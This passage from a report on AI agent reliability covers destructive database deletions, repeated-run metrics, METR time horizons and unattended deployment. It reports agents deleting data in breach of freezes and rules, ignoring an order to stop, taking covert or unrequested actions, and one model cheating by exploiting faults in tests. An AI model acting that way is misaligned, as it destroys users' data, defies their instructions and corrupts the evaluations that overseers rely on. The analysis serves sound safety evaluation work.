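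The other approach is to make deletions reversible, so that approval matters less. Railway's 48-hour delay lets a user who approved the wrong deletion undo it, and it would have saved PocketOS's data even if nobody had been watching. But a company that must delete personal data immediately has to wait or use another method, and the delay can't undo a payment or an email. For these, a prompt that shows the amount or the recipient is probably worth the interruption, provided the agent doesn't ask about everything else.

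Written rules are the weakest of these protections. Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited what the agents did. Crane also cites a Cursor agent that kept running commands after a user told it to run nothing. Rules may prevent many accidents that nobody hears about, but when one fails, some other part of the system has to block the call.

### Why the accidents give no rate

Four of the five agents ran on Claude models, but this doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than other models. Claude Code is widely used, and each new story about it prompts more users to report problems. Users of other companies' agents report similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro found a Supabase database empty after the agent tried to reset an administrator's password. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported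 that he asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted the database's disk, leaving an empty one. Each account comes from one user and is unverified.

Larger collections of cases have the same limit. Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The count includes much besides deletions. It also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions ran without trouble in those months. The number of cases could rise because more people use agents, even if each session has become safer.

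Controlled tests, such as Liu and colleagues' experiment in ToolSandbox, have a known number of trials, so they can be used to calculate a rate, but a simulated environment contains only the hazards its designers put there. To estimate how often agents make destructive calls in real use, a company would have to count those calls across a random sample of its users' sessions, including sessions in which a backup or a refused permission kept the user from losing anything.

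## Success on every run: measuring reliability over repeated and long tasks

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks an agent solved in one run, or the average over a few runs. It doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again, which matters a lot if nobody checks its work.

### At least once or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of tasks in a single run. Agent A always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

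| | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B would be better for finding a mathematical proof, because software can check each attempt and keep one that works. Agent A would be better for issuing refunds, because its owner could learn which requests not to give it.

To estimate both measures, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average these formulas over all tasks:

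```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports these measures for OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its graphical interface. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Clicking through windows can go wrong in ways that shell commands don't, so the gap between these two rates may be different for a coding agent.

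| Model | One run | All three runs | All three runs, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Part of the inconsistency came from vague instructions, which an agent could reasonably interpret differently from one run to the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions using the scripts that judged the results, so the last column shows what an agent could do if users always specified exactly what they wanted.

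Removing randomness from the model's choice of words worked less consistently. It raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs for two small open models, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Without randomness, a model may repeat the same mistake in every run.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only part of what people mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into twelve measures. In simplified form, the main formulas are:

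```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
robustness          = accuracy when disturbed / normal accuracy  (at most 1)
predictability      = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²
safety              = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)
```

**Consistency** is how similar repeated runs of the same task are. The outcome score is based on the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.04 if three of five succeed. The full consistency score also compares the actions in each run, their order, and the resources used.

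**Robustness** is the average of three such ratios, for faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

**Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are, and the maximum score is 1. An agent that did the worst possible damage in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions.

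A revision of the February 2026 preprint corrects an error in the consistency calculation and covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a simulated database. The evaluation left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

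Each model ran every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After the agent had finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also had a language model judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Even the newest models remained inconsistent in whether they succeeded at the same task from run to run. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

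The consistency formula makes some of this lag hard to interpret. If a model goes from failing a task every time to solving it in three runs out of five, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though the model has improved. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the hard tasks every time. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because a model that fails a task every time scores 0 on it.

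The study is also limited by its use of two benchmarks, one of them very small, with a single harness for each. It set randomness to zero where the models allowed it, which may make agents seem more reliable than they are in normal use. The revised version doesn't include late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for them.

### How errors add up in a long run

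Small error rates also add up within a single run. Suppose every call has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the task unless the agent repairs it. Without repairs, the chance that a run of 100 calls succeeds is 0.98^100, or 13%. If the agent repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.2% of calls ruin the task, and the chance of success rises to 0.998^100, or 82%.

| Fatal errors per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
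|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 0% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of a fatal error, regardless of the task or what happened earlier, but real tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks had no fatal errors and the other half had them on 4% of calls, the average would still be 2%, but 51% of the 100-call runs would succeed instead of 13%.

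METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence that a model's success rate differs between tasks, even when they take humans a similar time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six of METR's usual runs.

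Errors also cause other errors. In the website run described earlier, one failed directory change put every later page in the wrong folder. Counting each misplaced page as a separate error would make the agent seem much more error-prone than it was.

Checks can fail together too, because an agent that misunderstands a task may write a test based on the same misunderstanding. The 90% in the example is also optimistic. In the Terminal-Bench experiment on self-checking, agents caught 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those, or 30% of all the wrong ones. Those figures are for finished solutions, but if agents also repaired only 30% of fatal errors on individual calls, their chance of completing 100 calls would be 24%.

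### Time horizons at different success rates

METR measures how well agents handle longer tasks using the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

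Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the longest horizon for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, so the horizon at a higher success rate is more relevant to unattended use. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. The usual curve has the form

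```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness. GPT-5's two figures give a *b* of about 0.81, which can be used to extend the curve:

| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (implied by the curve) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (implied by the curve) |

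METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The last two rows therefore only indicate how quickly the horizon shrinks, and even the 80% figure falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

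The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models. In February 2026, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. The ratio for GPT-5 was 5.5. If the 27-hour model's ratio is between these, its 80% horizon is about two to five hours.

The gap between occasional and reliable success can be large on long tasks. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

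The horizons are uncertain because there are so few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting faults in the tests, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

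The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents do worse on ordinary work, which is less clearly specified than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them without needing human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's 80% horizon, based on the company's internal data, with an extrapolation from METR's chart. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about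 12 minutes.

Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR measured 27 hours two months later, at only 50% success. Even so, an 80% horizon of two to five hours would be 10 to 25 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may have been badly specified or impossible, which would lower OpenAI's figure without making the agent less capable. But an unattended agent would also get such tasks and have to recognise them.

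### What an agent needs to work unattended

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. A person can reject an assistant's failures, but when an agent works alone, any error that neither it nor its harness catches takes effect. Developers therefore need to reduce the rate of uncaught errors. Benchmarks that count wrong final results over repeated runs come close to measuring this rate, but they don't usually separate failures the agent reported from those it presented as successes.

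An agent can also reduce uncaught errors by passing doubtful cases to a person. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests and would get 100 wrong. It hands over the 150 it is least sure about:

| | Errors handed over | Errors left among the other 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence separates right from wrong well | 80 | 20 (2.4%) |
| Confidence is unrelated to success | 15 | 85 (10%) |

An agent that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to hand over. Researchers separately measure discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The researchers asked for confidence only after the task, which is too late if the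 agent has already paid out a refund. For irreversible actions, the useful measurement would be the agent's confidence just before the tool call.

Some errors will still get through, so operators have to limit the damage, mainly by restricting the agent's access and keeping recoverable backups. Tests such as τ-bench count broken rules in a simulation, but the worst outcome in real use depends on what the agent can access. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, therefore propose certifying each deployment, including its tools and credentials, instead of the model alone. A deployment that failed a minimum safety requirement would not be certified, however good its average performance.

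The working draft by Hsu and colleagues also covers what happens when an agent can't continue. At the highest level of autonomy, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside the agreed limits, and if the agent can't continue, the system moves to a safe state that the company has tested in advance. A person learns of this afterwards. One level down, the agent asks for help. Hsu and colleagues consider this handover the main risk at that level, because it depends on the agent recognising that it needs help.

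Stopping is the least well measured of these requirements. None of Rabanser and colleagues' twelve measures covers whether an agent stops when it should. Separate experiments have examined this, such as the study of terminal runs in which only 18% of failed agents stopped soon after going off course.

Even a good benchmark can't show that serious accidents are very rare. If an agent completes n independent runs without one, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 tasks make 130 runs, so a perfect record would rule out only rates above about 2.3%, and the evidence is weaker than that because the runs repeat the same tasks. Showing that accidents happen in fewer than one run in 5,000 would take about 15,000 clean runs. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a new model, tool or credential could void the result and require fresh tests. Confirming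 that an account can't delete the live database takes far fewer tests, but that check is enough only if the agent can't find another credential that allows the deletion.
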